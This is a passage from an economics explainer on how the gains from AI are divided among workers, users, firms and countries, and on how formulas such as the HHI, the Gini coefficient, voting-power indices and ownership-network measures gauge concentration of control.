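The table leaves out the claims staff, who lose 100 in every column. If they find work that pays 70, they are still 30 a year worse off. The state also loses the tax on their old wages, which at a rate of 25% is 25. That is more than it collects from profits in any column, though it recovers some when the staff find new jobs or when customers spend their savings elsewhere.

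Alternatives limit what a single supplier can charge. If an open-weight model could do the job for 40, the supplier would have to charge about 40 as well, and customers would gain 60 instead of 5. But that limit can rise once the claims staff have left. An insurer that wants to go back to human work then has to recruit and train a new department, and it might pay more than 100 to avoid that. A supplier may therefore sell cheaply at first and raise its price later.

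### The labour share, and why estimates differ

The labour share is the part of national income paid for work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), calculates it as the percentage of output that workers receive as pay and benefits. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that it was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* puts it at 63.9% in early 2000. The Bureau had earlier published 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026 and must since have revised that figure upwards, so a change of a few tenths of a percentage point means little.

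Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) gives a lower figure for the same quarter and reports that 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of US income. Its figure covers the whole economy but counts only employees' pay, while the Bureau's leaves out government, non-profits and farms, and adds an estimate for the self-employed.

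The estimate for the self-employed is rough. Suppose a plumber works 2,000 hours a year and makes $120,000 from her own business, while employees earn an average of $40 an hour. The Bureau's method counts $80,000 of her income as pay for work and the other $40,000 as a return on capital. *Accounting for the Self-Employed in Labour Share Estimates*, an OECD working paper, instead compares the self-employed with employees who have the same education and work in the same industry. This method raised the estimated US labour share by 2.5 percentage points but did not change its trend between 2003 and 2009.

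A bigger disagreement is over which measure of total income to divide workers' pay by. In *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, Richard DiSalvo and Erica York of the Tax Foundation, a think tank, object to treating everything that workers do not receive as income for owners. In the second quarter of 2026, employees received 50.4 cents of each dollar of gross income. Nearly 17 cents covered depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software, and about 10 cents went to taxes on production, imports and corporate profits. Employees received 68.3% of what remained, close to the 69% of the late 1940s but below the 75% of the 1970s.

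Tariffs raise the part of income that does not go to workers, even if no owner gains. Computers and software depreciate quickly, so heavy spending on data centres can push down labour's share of gross income before anyone has made a profit from them. DiSalvo and York still find a shift towards owners, with profits, interest and rents rising from 17% of net income in 2000 to 22.6%.

Much of the fall in labour's share of income came before generative AI. *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (Joel Prakken, Haver Analytics, 2026) excludes production and import taxes from private business income. By this measure, labour's share fell from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022, but did not fall between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and early 2026, when the data end. Prakken expects AI agents to reduce the share eventually, because they can replace some workers almost completely and are getting cheaper.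 Some economists quoted by S&P Global (2026) think this has already begun. That is plausible, but the recent fall in the official figure is poor evidence for it, because rising tariffs can also lower that figure.

ITIF's *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (2026) gives a different reason not to be alarmed. Between early 2015 and early 2026, companies' dividend and interest payments grew by 52%, less than the 72% growth in the income of households and government. But the profits that companies kept for reinvestment grew by 168%, and those profits still belong to shareholders, who can gain through a higher share price instead of a dividend.

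The labour share also does not show differences between workers, since a star AI researcher's bonus and a cleaner's wage both count as labour income. The labour share would be almost the same in the second and third columns of the insurance example, because it does not separate the profits of insurers, AI suppliers and chipmakers.

### Have workers lost jobs or pay?

Payroll records can show who is losing work long before national accounts do. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do.

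They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations 19% lower relative to the rest than at the start of the period. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

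This gap opened mostly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. It was widest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to assist their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap is also smaller in national surveys and when they compare occupations with similar characteristics. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed, among firms in the data since 2018.

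| What the comparison takes into account | Relative fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 |
| Remote work, college degrees and interest rates | 8.0 |

The last figure's margin of error runs from a relative fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3, so it is compatible with both zero and the full original gap. Adjusting for education may remove a rival explanation, but it may also remove part of AI's effect, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.

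Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, blame remote work instead. They argue that juniors are less attractive to hire when they work remotely because they are harder to supervise and learn more slowly. Remote work and AI affect largely the same occupations, so a study of AI alone may include the effects of remote work in its estimate. They examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they analyse remote work and AI separately, each predicts that juniors' share of new hires falls by about 5 percentage points more in a highly exposed occupation, such as financial analyst, than in a much less exposed one, such as carpenter. When they analyse the two together, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and often cannot be distinguished from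 zero.

The timing also suggests that AI was not the only cause. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* reports that in all four countries, juniors' share of new hires was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's own measure, most of the gap they had found remained. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count young people on the payrolls of established firms up to mid-2026, whereas Lambert and Schindler measure juniors' share of new hires up to 2025. Remote work may well have started the decline and AI continued it, but neither study can show how much each contributed.

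Evidence on pay also conflicts. Lambert and Schindler cite a 2025 study by Azar and co-authors, who found that starting pay for junior posts fell by 6.3% in firms exposed to AI. They also cite Humlum and Vestergaard, who found little effect on earnings or hours in Denmark two years after ChatGPT's release. The economist Joshua Mask found lower pay among new workers in jobs suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a change in employment but not in base pay. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they note that base pay excludes bonuses and shares, through which senior staff might receive part of the gains.

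If AI is causing even part of the decline, the people it harms are hard to identify. A graduate whom an insurer never hired has neither the severance pay nor the union representation that a dismissed claims handler may have.

### What users gain from cheap or free services

People who use free chatbots receive a benefit that wage and profit figures don't include. Economists call it consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to someone and what they pay for it. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated it in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025) by asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98. Across about 82 million users and twelve months, that comes to roughly $97 billion for 2024, many times what the main AI companies earned from these products in the United States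 that year.

Prices have also fallen quickly. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT fell from $20 per million tokens (words or parts of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Users who are content with that level of ability get nearly all of the savings, as customers do in the first column of the insurance example. Those who always want the newest model, or who use AI far more as it gets cheaper, may pay more.

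People can't spend consumer surplus, however, and the survey method can count dependence as a benefit. Suppose an office worker would happily do without a chatbot if her colleagues did too, but they all use one and she would fall behind without it. She might ask for $300 to give it up for a month. The survey would record a $300 gain, even if she was no better off than before any of them had one.

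### Who earns the profits, and who owns the shares?

So far, chipmakers have earned much more from AI than some of their customers. Nvidia made a profit of about $120 billion on revenue of about $216 billion in the year to January 2026, or 56 cents on every dollar. OpenAI reportedly made an operating loss of $7.8 billion on revenue of $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025. Its investors were in effect paying for some of its users' gains and some of its suppliers' profits. They accepted this in the hope of larger profits later, which would have to come from lower costs, more customers, advertising or higher prices.

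American workers also own shares through their retirement accounts, as Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* notes. More than half of American families own some shares, but most of them own few. Federal Reserve data show that the richest 1% of households hold about half of American households' shares and fund holdings, and the poorer half hold about 1%.

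If AI adds $1 trillion to the value of these holdings and everyone owns the same mix of shares, the richest 1% gain about $500 billion, or about $380,000 per household. The poorer half gain about $10 billion, or about $150 per household. Ownership of AI companies may be even more unequal, because founders, early employees and venture capital funds own much of a company before the public can buy shares.

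### What revenue per employee measures

*The AI Regime* (Moggi, 2026), a working paper from the Sant'Anna School in Pisa, argues that an AI company's revenue per employee measures how much money it captures, not how much it produces. Commentators often cite this ratio as proof of extraordinary productivity. A company with a high ratio may be efficient, but it may also be able to charge high prices because it controls models or computing that others need.

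The insurance example shows how revenue per employee can rise without an increase in output. Suppose the AI supplier has 50 employees and charges each of its 100 insurers 20. Its revenue is 2,000, or 40 per employee. If its rivals disappear and it raises the price to 95, revenue per employee rises to 190, although the supplier processes no more claims than before.

A company can also raise its revenue per employee by moving work to contractors or cutting staff. Block's job cuts, for example, would raise the ratio by about two-thirds if revenue stayed the same. That increase would not show whether AI had taken over the work, the remaining staff were working longer hours, or some of the work had stopped.

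Moggi points out that a language model's answers vary with context and have no standard unit. This makes it hard to show whether output has risen, but it doesn't prove that AI companies produce little. Competition offers a partial test of whether a company's high revenue per employee comes from efficiency or pricing power. If that figure stays high after customers gain several equally good alternatives, efficiency becomes the better explanation.

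The ratio has another use, as a rough sign of how little a company depends on its workforce for each dollar it earns.

### Which countries gain?

Suppose the insurer operates in a country with no AI supplier of its own. If suppliers compete, 20 of the 100 the insurer used to pay in local wages goes abroad, and local customers gain 80. If there is only one supplier, 95 goes abroad and local customers gain 5. Either way, the local state loses the tax on those wages, and other countries tax most of the supplier's profit.

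Countries that sell office work to foreigners face a worse version of this. The Philippines has about 1.8 million people working in call centres and similar services. If AI replaces a team in Manila that answers calls for an American bank, even strong competition would pass the saving to the bank's American customers and none of it to the Philippines.

AI use is not always highest in the countries where companies build it. Microsoft estimated that about 16% of the world's population used generative AI in the second half of 2025, with about 25% using it in richer countries and 14% in poorer ones. The United Arab Emirates ranked first at 64%, while the United States ranked 24th at about 28%. Users abroad can therefore receive a good deal of the consumer surplus even though American and Taiwanese companies earn much of the profit.

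Governments have struggled to tax that profit where the customers are. Some charge a digital services tax on the local revenue of large technology companies, at 2% in the United Kingdom and 3% in France. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025, just before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. In January 2026 more than 140 countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the main parts of a 15% global minimum tax. Poorer countries can still charge value added tax on their citizens' subscriptions, but their consumers bear most of that tax.

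The same price is also a larger burden in poorer countries. A $20 monthly subscription equals about 0.3% of output per person in the United States and about 9% in India. In 2025 OpenAI introduced a cheaper plan in India for 399 rupees a month, roughly $4.50, and then offered it free for a year. Indian users benefited from the offer, and so did OpenAI, which gained data and a large group of habitual users whom it could later charge.

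Citizens can also share in foreign profits if their state invests abroad. Norway's oil fund has an average stake of about 1.5% in the world's listed companies, including American AI and chip companies. Norwegians benefit when these shares rise, though the fund's small stakes give them almost no control over the companies. Countries without savings to invest can't do the same.

### Sharing the gains without sharing control

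Several proposals would spread the gains from AI while leaving the owners of AI companies in charge. They differ in who sets the terms and who could withdraw them.

| Scheme | Who decides how much, and for whom | Who could revoke it |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | The company when it signs, then the trustees who spend the money | The company, unless a court enforces the promise |
| Public equity fund | The legislature and the fund's managers | A later legislature, within constitutional limits |
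| Tax on capital | The legislature | A later legislature |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | The Foundation's directors | Those directors, under the supervision of two attorneys general |
| Direct payments | The legislature | A later legislature, often in an ordinary budget |

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. On their illustrative scale, a company would give away none of its profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of those between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of any above 10%.

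If world output is $120 trillion, the first threshold is $120 billion, about what Nvidia earned in its 2026 financial year. A company with a $2 trillion profit would give 1% of the $1.08 trillion between the first two thresholds and 20% of the $800 billion above the second, for a total of about $171 billion, or roughly $21 for each person on Earth.

The promise costs a company almost nothing while such profits look unlikely, so it has a reason to sign early. But its motive to escape the promise is strongest just when the promise becomes valuable, and it might do so by moving profits to an affiliate that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues want the clause to be a binding contract, but any court might struggle to enforce it against a company that earned several per cent of world output.

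OpenAI has already withdrawn a similar promise. From 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any further returns going to the non-profit. Its recapitalisation in October 2025 replaced those capped stakes with ordinary shares.

**The OpenAI Foundation.** The non-profit's stake in OpenAI was worth $130 billion at the company's recapitalisation. If it spent 5% of that each year, a common rate for foundations, it could give away $6.5 billion a year, or about 80 cents per person worldwide. It can do more good by concentrating the money on a few problems than by dividing it equally among everyone, and it has said it will begin with health and making society more resilient to AI. But its directors choose those problems, and no member of the public can claim a share. Unlike the recipients under a windfall clause, the Foundation also controls the company.

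**Taxes and public funds.** In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman proposed that large companies pay an annual tax of 2.5% of their market value, in shares, to a fund that would distribute money and shares to all adult Americans. If a company paid this tax in new shares for ten years, its private owners would keep about 78% of it and the public would have received the rest. Non-voting shares would leave a founder's control unaffected, but if the shares carried votes, whoever cast the fund's votes would become a powerful shareholder in every large company.

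A tax on profits doesn't change who owns a company, but companies can reduce it by reporting their profits in another country. It also raises little from a company that is still losing money, even one whose shares are worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Direct payments of $1,000 a month to each of about 270 million American adults would cost some $3.2 trillion a year. Texas Border Business reports that US corporate profits ran at an annual rate of $4.7 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, so the payments would use up more than two-thirds of all profits, not just those from AI. Smaller payments are affordable today, but payments large enough to replace a wage would need either a much larger economy or much higher taxes on everything else.

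Alaska has combined a public fund with direct payments for longer than anywhere else. Its Permanent Fund invests part of the state's oil revenue and has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. The state's constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker, facing a budget deficit, cut that year's dividend by about half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that he had the power to do so. In 2018 Alaskans elected a new governor who promised to restore the full amount, but the legislature has continued to pay less than the old formula requires.

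## Which formulas measure concentration, and what does each miss?

Alaskans receive a dividend from their state's fund but do not run the companies it invests in, so income figures can't show who holds power. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have formulas that show this better. Nearly all are calculated from shares of something, such as sales, votes or ownership, and they can give very different results for the same market.

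### Four measures of one market

Suppose six companies sell accounting software in a country, with 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 5% and 5% of sales.

The four-firm concentration ratio adds up the four largest market shares, which here gives 90%. It is easy to understand, but Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Power and Control in Complex Networks* that the choice of four is arbitrary. The ratio also ignores how the four firms split that 90%. It would be the same if the largest had 75% and the other three had 5% each.

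The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) squares each share before adding them up:

40² + 25² + 15² + 10² + 5² + 5² = 2,600

A market with a single seller scores 10,000, and one with thousands of tiny sellers scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the leader in the example accounts for 1,600 of the 2,600 points. The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the measure in 1945, in a book about how large states use smaller countries' dependence on trade to gain political power. Orris Herfindahl later applied it to industry.

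Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of firms, meaning the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. For the software market this is 3.8. This number is easier to picture than the HHI, but it can hide differences between markets. If one company has half the market and 1,000 tiny rivals split the rest equally, the HHI is about 2,500, the same as for four equal companies. The large company probably has more freedom to set its prices than any of the four would.

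The Gini coefficient, which economists mostly use for incomes, measures inequality among the firms that are present. It is 0 when all of them are the same size and approaches 1 when one of many has nearly everything. The calculation ranks the n firms from smallest to largest, multiplies each share by its rank and adds up the results. It then doubles that sum, divides it by n times the total of the shares, and subtracts (n + 1)/n. The sum before doubling is 470 here, so the Gini is 940/600 − 7/6, or 0.40.

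Now suppose 100 hobbyists each launch a product and win 0.01% of sales. Together they take 1% of the market from the six established companies, each of which loses sales in proportion to its market share.

| Measure | Six companies | With 100 tiny entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top four | 90% | 89.1% |
| HHI | 2,600 | 2,548 |
| Effective number of firms | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.40 | 0.96 |

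Customers have slightly more choice than before, but the Gini has risen almost to its maximum. The HHI hardly moves because it combines the number of firms with the inequality between them. It equals 10,000 × (1 + c²)/n, where c is the standard deviation of the shares divided by their average. The entrants multiply n by about 18 and 1 + c² by about 17, so the two changes nearly cancel. The Gini reflects only the inequality, so it would also be 0 for two companies that split a market equally, even though customers would have little choice. It works better for a fixed population, such as a country's households, than for a market that firms can enter and leave.

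### The thresholds in US merger law

American regulators use the HHI to decide which mergers to be suspicious of. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market is highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. The department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. The companies can try to rebut this presumption with other evidence.

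A merger between firms with shares a and b adds 2ab to the HHI, because (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by 2ab. If the software companies with 15% and 5% merged, the HHI would rise by 150 to 2,750, and the regulators would presume the merger illegal. If the two smallest companies merged, the HHI would rise by only 50, so the regulators would not presume that merger illegal even though the market is highly concentrated.

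The thresholds are partly a matter of judgement. Six equal firms score 1,667 and five score 2,000, so 1,800 falls between them. The regulators used thresholds of 1,800 and 100 from 1982 and raised them to 2,500 and 200 in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). In 2023 they returned to the older figures. The presumption would have covered the merger between the companies with 15% and 5% in 2024 but not in 2022, though the merger's effect on customers would have been the same. The regulators attribute the 2023 change to experience and evidence since 2010, but they did not present that evidence.

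These guidelines came from the Biden administration, and Trump's appointees kept them. Reason's *Meet the New FTC* criticised the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, for confirming an approach "based on market shares". JD Supra's *Here to Stay?* reports that the Department of Justice also left the guidelines in effect. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a law firm's review of that year's third quarter, still treats them as current.

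By contrast, the European Commission's draft merger guidelines would sort market shares into bands, from "low" at 10–25% to "very high" above 50%, but would no longer treat shares or concentration thresholds as decisive on their own, according to Mondaq's *A Guide To The Proposed Changes To EU Merger Rules*.

The American thresholds apply only to mergers. A company that reaches 90% of a market by winning customers never triggers them, although regulators can still sue it for abusing a monopoly.

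### Two companies with the same owner

Market shares are calculated for each company, but one person may control several companies. Three equal firms have an HHI of about 3,333. If one owner controls two of them, it makes more sense to count those two as a single firm with two-thirds of the market, which raises the HHI to about 5,556 and lowers the effective number of firms from 3 to 1.8. Sales figures would not show this common control, because the three companies still sell under their own names.

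Partial ownership is harder to measure. The economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop devised a modified HHI that accounts for how much the people who run each firm gain from their rivals' profits. For example, if the sole owner of firm A buys 30% of its rival, firm B, she gains from B's profits as well as A's.

| What the owner of A has in B | Modified HHI |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,333 |
| 30% of the shares, without votes | 3,667 |
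| 30% of the shares, and full control | 7,370 |
| All the shares | 5,556 |

The figure is highest when the owner controls B but receives only 30% of its profits. Each euro of profit she moves from B to A costs her 30 cents and earns her a full euro, so she has a reason to run B badly. If she owned all of B, she would bear the whole loss. Extra votes for founders create the same gap between control and share of profits, but this affects competition only if the founder also has a stake in a rival.

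The modified index assumes that managers know what their owners hold elsewhere and act on it, which economists dispute. But it shows why an analyst has to say whether she is grouping companies by ownership or by control. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, mostly without voting rights. Counting all three as one firm would exaggerate the link between them, and counting them as unrelated would understate it.

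### Why 49 votes can be worth no more than one

Within a company or a council, power depends on which groups can win a vote. The Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed in the 1960s, counts how often each voter is critical, meaning that a winning coalition would lose if that voter left. Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a decision needs 51. A is critical in three winning coalitions, while B and C are critical in one each, so B has no more power than C on this index.

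| Coalition | Votes | Does it win? | Critical members |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | No | None |
| B | 49 | No | None |
| C | 1 | No | None |
| A and B | 99 | Yes | A and B |
| A and C | 51 | Yes | A and C |
| B and C | 50 | No | None |
| A, B and C | 100 | Yes | A |

When all three vote together, only A is critical, because A and C still have 51 votes without B, and A and B still have 99 without C. Of the five times a member is critical, A accounts for three (60%) and B and C for one each (20%). B is critical no more often than C, even though it has 49 times as many votes.

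A small change in the quota or in who holds the votes can greatly change who has power. If a decision needed 52 votes, A and C could no longer win together, so A and B would each have 50% of the power and C would have none. If A instead bought one vote from B, A would have 51 votes and all the power. The HHI of the votes stays at 4,902 when the quota rises and barely changes when A buys the extra vote. The founder with 52.6% of her company's votes is in the same position as A with 51 votes, so her Banzhaf index is 100% and the public's is zero.

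The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik had proposed a different count in 1954. In the Shapley-Shubik index, voters join a coalition one at a time, and the one whose votes bring it up to the quota is pivotal. A voter's index is the share of possible orders in which it is pivotal. Three voters can join in six orders. B is pivotal in the order A, B, C, and C is pivotal in the order A, C, B. A is pivotal in the other four, because B and C together have only 50 votes and cannot reach the quota without A. The index is therefore 67% for A and 17% each for B and C.

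Both indices rate B and C as equally powerful, but they differ on how far ahead A is. Banzhaf's index gives every coalition the same weight, while Shapley and Shubik's gives the same weight to every order of joining. B and C can join before A in two orders, so A gets more credit for completing that coalition under the second index. Real shareholders don't form coalitions at random, so neither answer is the correct one. If A and B were rivals who never voted together, every winning coalition would need C, whose single vote could then matter a great deal.

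Abeltino and colleagues add that the classic indices treat each vote as a separate game. These indices cannot account for what happens if B is itself a company and C owns most of it. They also don't cover decisions that never come to a vote, which include most of what a chief executive does.

### Control through chains of ownership

Chains of ownership let people control far more than they own. Suppose an investor holds 51% of a company with €20 million of revenue, and that company holds 51% of another with €100 million. Her share of the revenue is €10.2 million from the first company and €26 million from the second, about €36 million in all. But she can outvote everyone else at both, so she controls their combined revenue of €120 million.

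Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, applied this idea worldwide. From a 2007 database of about 30 million companies and shareholders, they identified 43,060 transnational corporations and followed every chain of ownership to and from them. The resulting network had about 600,000 companies and shareholders and a million ownership links.

Vitali and colleagues then calculated each shareholder's network control, using operating revenue as the measure of a company's value. Their main rule gives a majority shareholder full control of a company and other shareholders none. A shareholder's network control is the revenue of the companies it controls directly, plus the revenue of the companies those control in turn. Simple addition would count the same control repeatedly when companies own shares in each other, directly or in a circle, so Vitali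 and colleagues developed a method to correct for this.

"The Network of Global Corporate Control" reports that 737 shareholders, or 0.61% of the total, held 80% of the control over the value of transnational corporations. Revenue was less concentrated, with the top 4.35% of companies accounting for 80% of it. The ownership network had a core of about 1,300 companies, which together held around three-quarters of the ownership of one another. Within the core, 147 companies held nearly 40% of all the control. Three-quarters of the core companies were financial firms.

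Newspapers went well beyond these findings when they reported that a few companies run the world. The percentages refer to control over transnational corporations, not the whole economy. Vitali and colleagues noted that no study had shown whether the core ever acted as a bloc. Financial firms often hold shares for clients and may not want to manage the companies, although the paper argues that they are at least in a position to influence them. The 50 largest holders in the 2007 data included the bank Lehman Brothers, which collapsed the following year.

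The majority rule has drawn the most criticism. Under it, a shareholder with 49% has no control, and a company whose largest shareholder has 30% has no controller. Such companies are common. One study found that more than half of the world's listed firms in 2012 had no shareholder with over 20% of the votes. In 2015, the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street combined would have been the largest owner of 88% of the companies in the S&P 500, a list of large American firms, though their stakes rarely exceeded 10%. Lowering the threshold creates the same problem at a different cutoff. China's state grid company owns 40% of the company that runs the Philippine power grid, so it has control under a 20% rule and none under a 50% rule. Vitali and colleagues also tested two rules that let minority shareholders keep some control, and still found that control was highly concentrated.

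*The power of corporate control in the global ownership network* (Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki, 2020) replaced the threshold with a probability based on the Shapley-Shubik index. In its example, shareholders B, C and D own 40%, 30% and 30% of a company. None has a majority, but any two can win together, so each has a one-in-three chance of getting its way. If C also owns half of D, and an outsider, E, owns the other half, C has a one-half chance of prevailing in D, which would give it 60% of the company and outright control. Otherwise, C keeps its one-in-three chance. C's total chance is therefore 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3), or two-thirds. B's chance falls to one-sixth, even though it has the largest direct stake.

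Mizuno and colleagues calculated this index for 69 million shareholders in 49 million companies, using data from 2016. They found that governments had more control, and financial institutions less, than earlier work had suggested. This difference can't all be attributed to the method, because the data was also nine years newer and covered every kind of company, not just transnational corporations and those linked to them. The index measures only what shareholders could do if they formed coalitions at random, so an index fund that always votes with management would get the same score as an activist investor with the same shares.

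The calculation leaves out shareholders in the middle of a chain, such as a fund manager who votes shares bought with other people's money. A sequel, *The flow of corporate control in the global ownership network* (Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki, 2023), adds a measure of how much control passes through these intermediaries. This matters when deciding whom to hold to account, because the manager who casts the vote is not the saver who owns the shares.

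### Chokepoints

A supplier can gain a hold over a company without owning any of its shares, if the company can't manage without what the supplier sells. A chokepoint is a place in a supply chain where one firm or country provides something essential that has no ready substitute.

Suppose an industry makes a million machines a year and sells them for €10,000 each, or €10 billion in total. Every machine needs a €5 valve that only one company makes. The valve company's sales are €5 million a year, or 0.05% of the industry's revenue. If it doubled its price, each machine would cost €5 more to make, which hardly anyone would notice. But if it stopped delivering, the industry would have to shut down once its stock of valves ran out. If that stock lasted three months and building another valve factory took 18, the industry would lose 15 months of sales, or €12.5 billion, which is 2,500 times the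 valve company's annual sales.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, draws the same distinction between price and supply. When an input is a small part of a product's cost, the danger is losing the input rather than paying more for it. His working paper finds that concentration in AI's supply chain is highest among physical inputs of this kind.

Whether the formulas detect the valve company depends on how an analyst defines the market. In a market for its type of valve, the company's share is 100% and the HHI is 10,000. In a market for all machine parts, it would look like one of thousands of small suppliers. The industry the company can stop might have ten equal firms and an HHI of only 1,000.

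Network measures can also help find chokepoints. One, flow betweenness, estimates how much of the flow between all other firms passes through a given firm. A high score shows that many routes currently run through that firm, but not whether customers could find or build another.

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami in Japan closed the only factory in the world that made a shimmering pigment called Xirallic. Several carmakers had to restrict orders for certain colours, but they kept selling cars because customers could choose another shade. Although the pigment had no exact substitute, carmakers could build cars without it, whereas a missing brake component would have stopped production. This fits Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat's 2016 finding that natural disasters hurt firms most when the affected supplier made something specific to them that was hard to replace.

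A supplier takes a risk when it uses a chokepoint to threaten its customers. The valve company would lose all its income if it stopped selling, and even an empty threat might persuade the industry to pay for a second factory, so the company may be able to use the threat only once. A government that controls the company can more easily accept the loss, since €5 million is trivial to a state that wants a concession on something else. Hirschman's book made a similar point about trade, arguing that dependence gives power to whichever side would suffer less if trade stopped. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how states use chokepoints to cut adversaries off from networks when the central firms are in the states' own territory.

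### Does concentration show market power?

Market power is the ability to profitably keep prices above the competitive level or quality below it. The European Commission's draft definition also includes the ability to hold back innovation, privacy or resilience, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Draft Merger Guidelines*. Economists long tried to infer market power from concentration, but many now warn against this.

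Akimitsu recounts several warnings about concentration measures. Steven Berry and co-authors argued in 2019 that researchers should study particular industries instead of inferring market power from concentration figures. Carl Shapiro pointed out that concentration can rise because an efficient firm wins customers. If the leader in the software market halved its price and its share grew from 40% to 60%, the HHI would rise and customers would be better off.

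How a market is defined can also determine whether concentration appears to rise or fall. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and co-authors found that concentration in the United States rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. This can happen when a national chain opens a shop in a town that had only one, because the chain's national share grows while local shoppers get a second option. A 2026 study of narrowly defined product markets found that the median HHI fell between 1994 and 2019.

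Other evidence points to growing market power. Jan De Loecker and co-authors estimated that American firms' average markup over marginal cost rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. Markups are more direct evidence of market power than concentration figures because they compare prices with costs. But firms' accounts don't record marginal cost, so researchers must estimate it, and Chad Syverson has warned that such estimates rest on strong assumptions.

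The same HHI can go with very different prices because margins also depend on demand and on how firms compete. In Cournot's standard model, firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. The average profit margin, as a fraction of the price, then equals the HHI (on a scale from 0 to 1) divided by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage of sales the market loses when prices rise by 1%. At the software market's HHI of 0.26, the average margin would be 13% if the elasticity is 2 and 52% if it is 0.5. If firms instead compete on price and sell identical products, even two of them may undercut each other until the margin disappears.

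In the insurance example, an open-weight alternative cut the most the only AI supplier could charge from 95 to about 40, but the HHI would stay at 10,000 if no insurer switched.

Concentration is still a useful first screen, because markets with many equal sellers seldom cause concern and shares are fairly easy to measure. Separately measuring the things that turn a large share into power is the better response to the economists' warning.

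**Substitutes.** Regulators ask whether the only seller of a product could profitably raise its price by, say, 5%. Suppose the seller has 100 customers, charges each €1 and makes 45 cents on each sale. After the increase it makes 50 cents, so it needs 90 customers to earn the same profit as before. If more than ten would leave, the product has good substitutes, and the market should include them.

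The main questions about entry are how long a new supplier would need, how much it would have to spend before its first sale, and whether earlier newcomers survived. Entry that takes two months limits a company's prices far more than entry that takes ten years. Akimitsu finds that for several minerals, refining is much more concentrated than the deposits. Other countries could therefore build refineries, though not quickly.

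**Switching costs.** Suppose one software company charges €600 a year, an equally good rival charges €500, and moving a firm's accounts costs €250. A customer who expects to need the software for two years would save only €200 in fees by switching, so it stays. One who expects to need it for three years would save €300, so it leaves. Researchers can estimate switching costs by counting how many customers leave after a price rise.

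Akimitsu argues that market boundaries are already settled for the parts of the AI supply chain he measures, because each is a single step for which users have no substitute. That is plausible for a machine that only one company in the world can make, but it still depends on technology. If an engineer found a way to do without the machine, the argument would no longer hold, and market shares would not have changed beforehand.

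## How concentrated is control of AI now?

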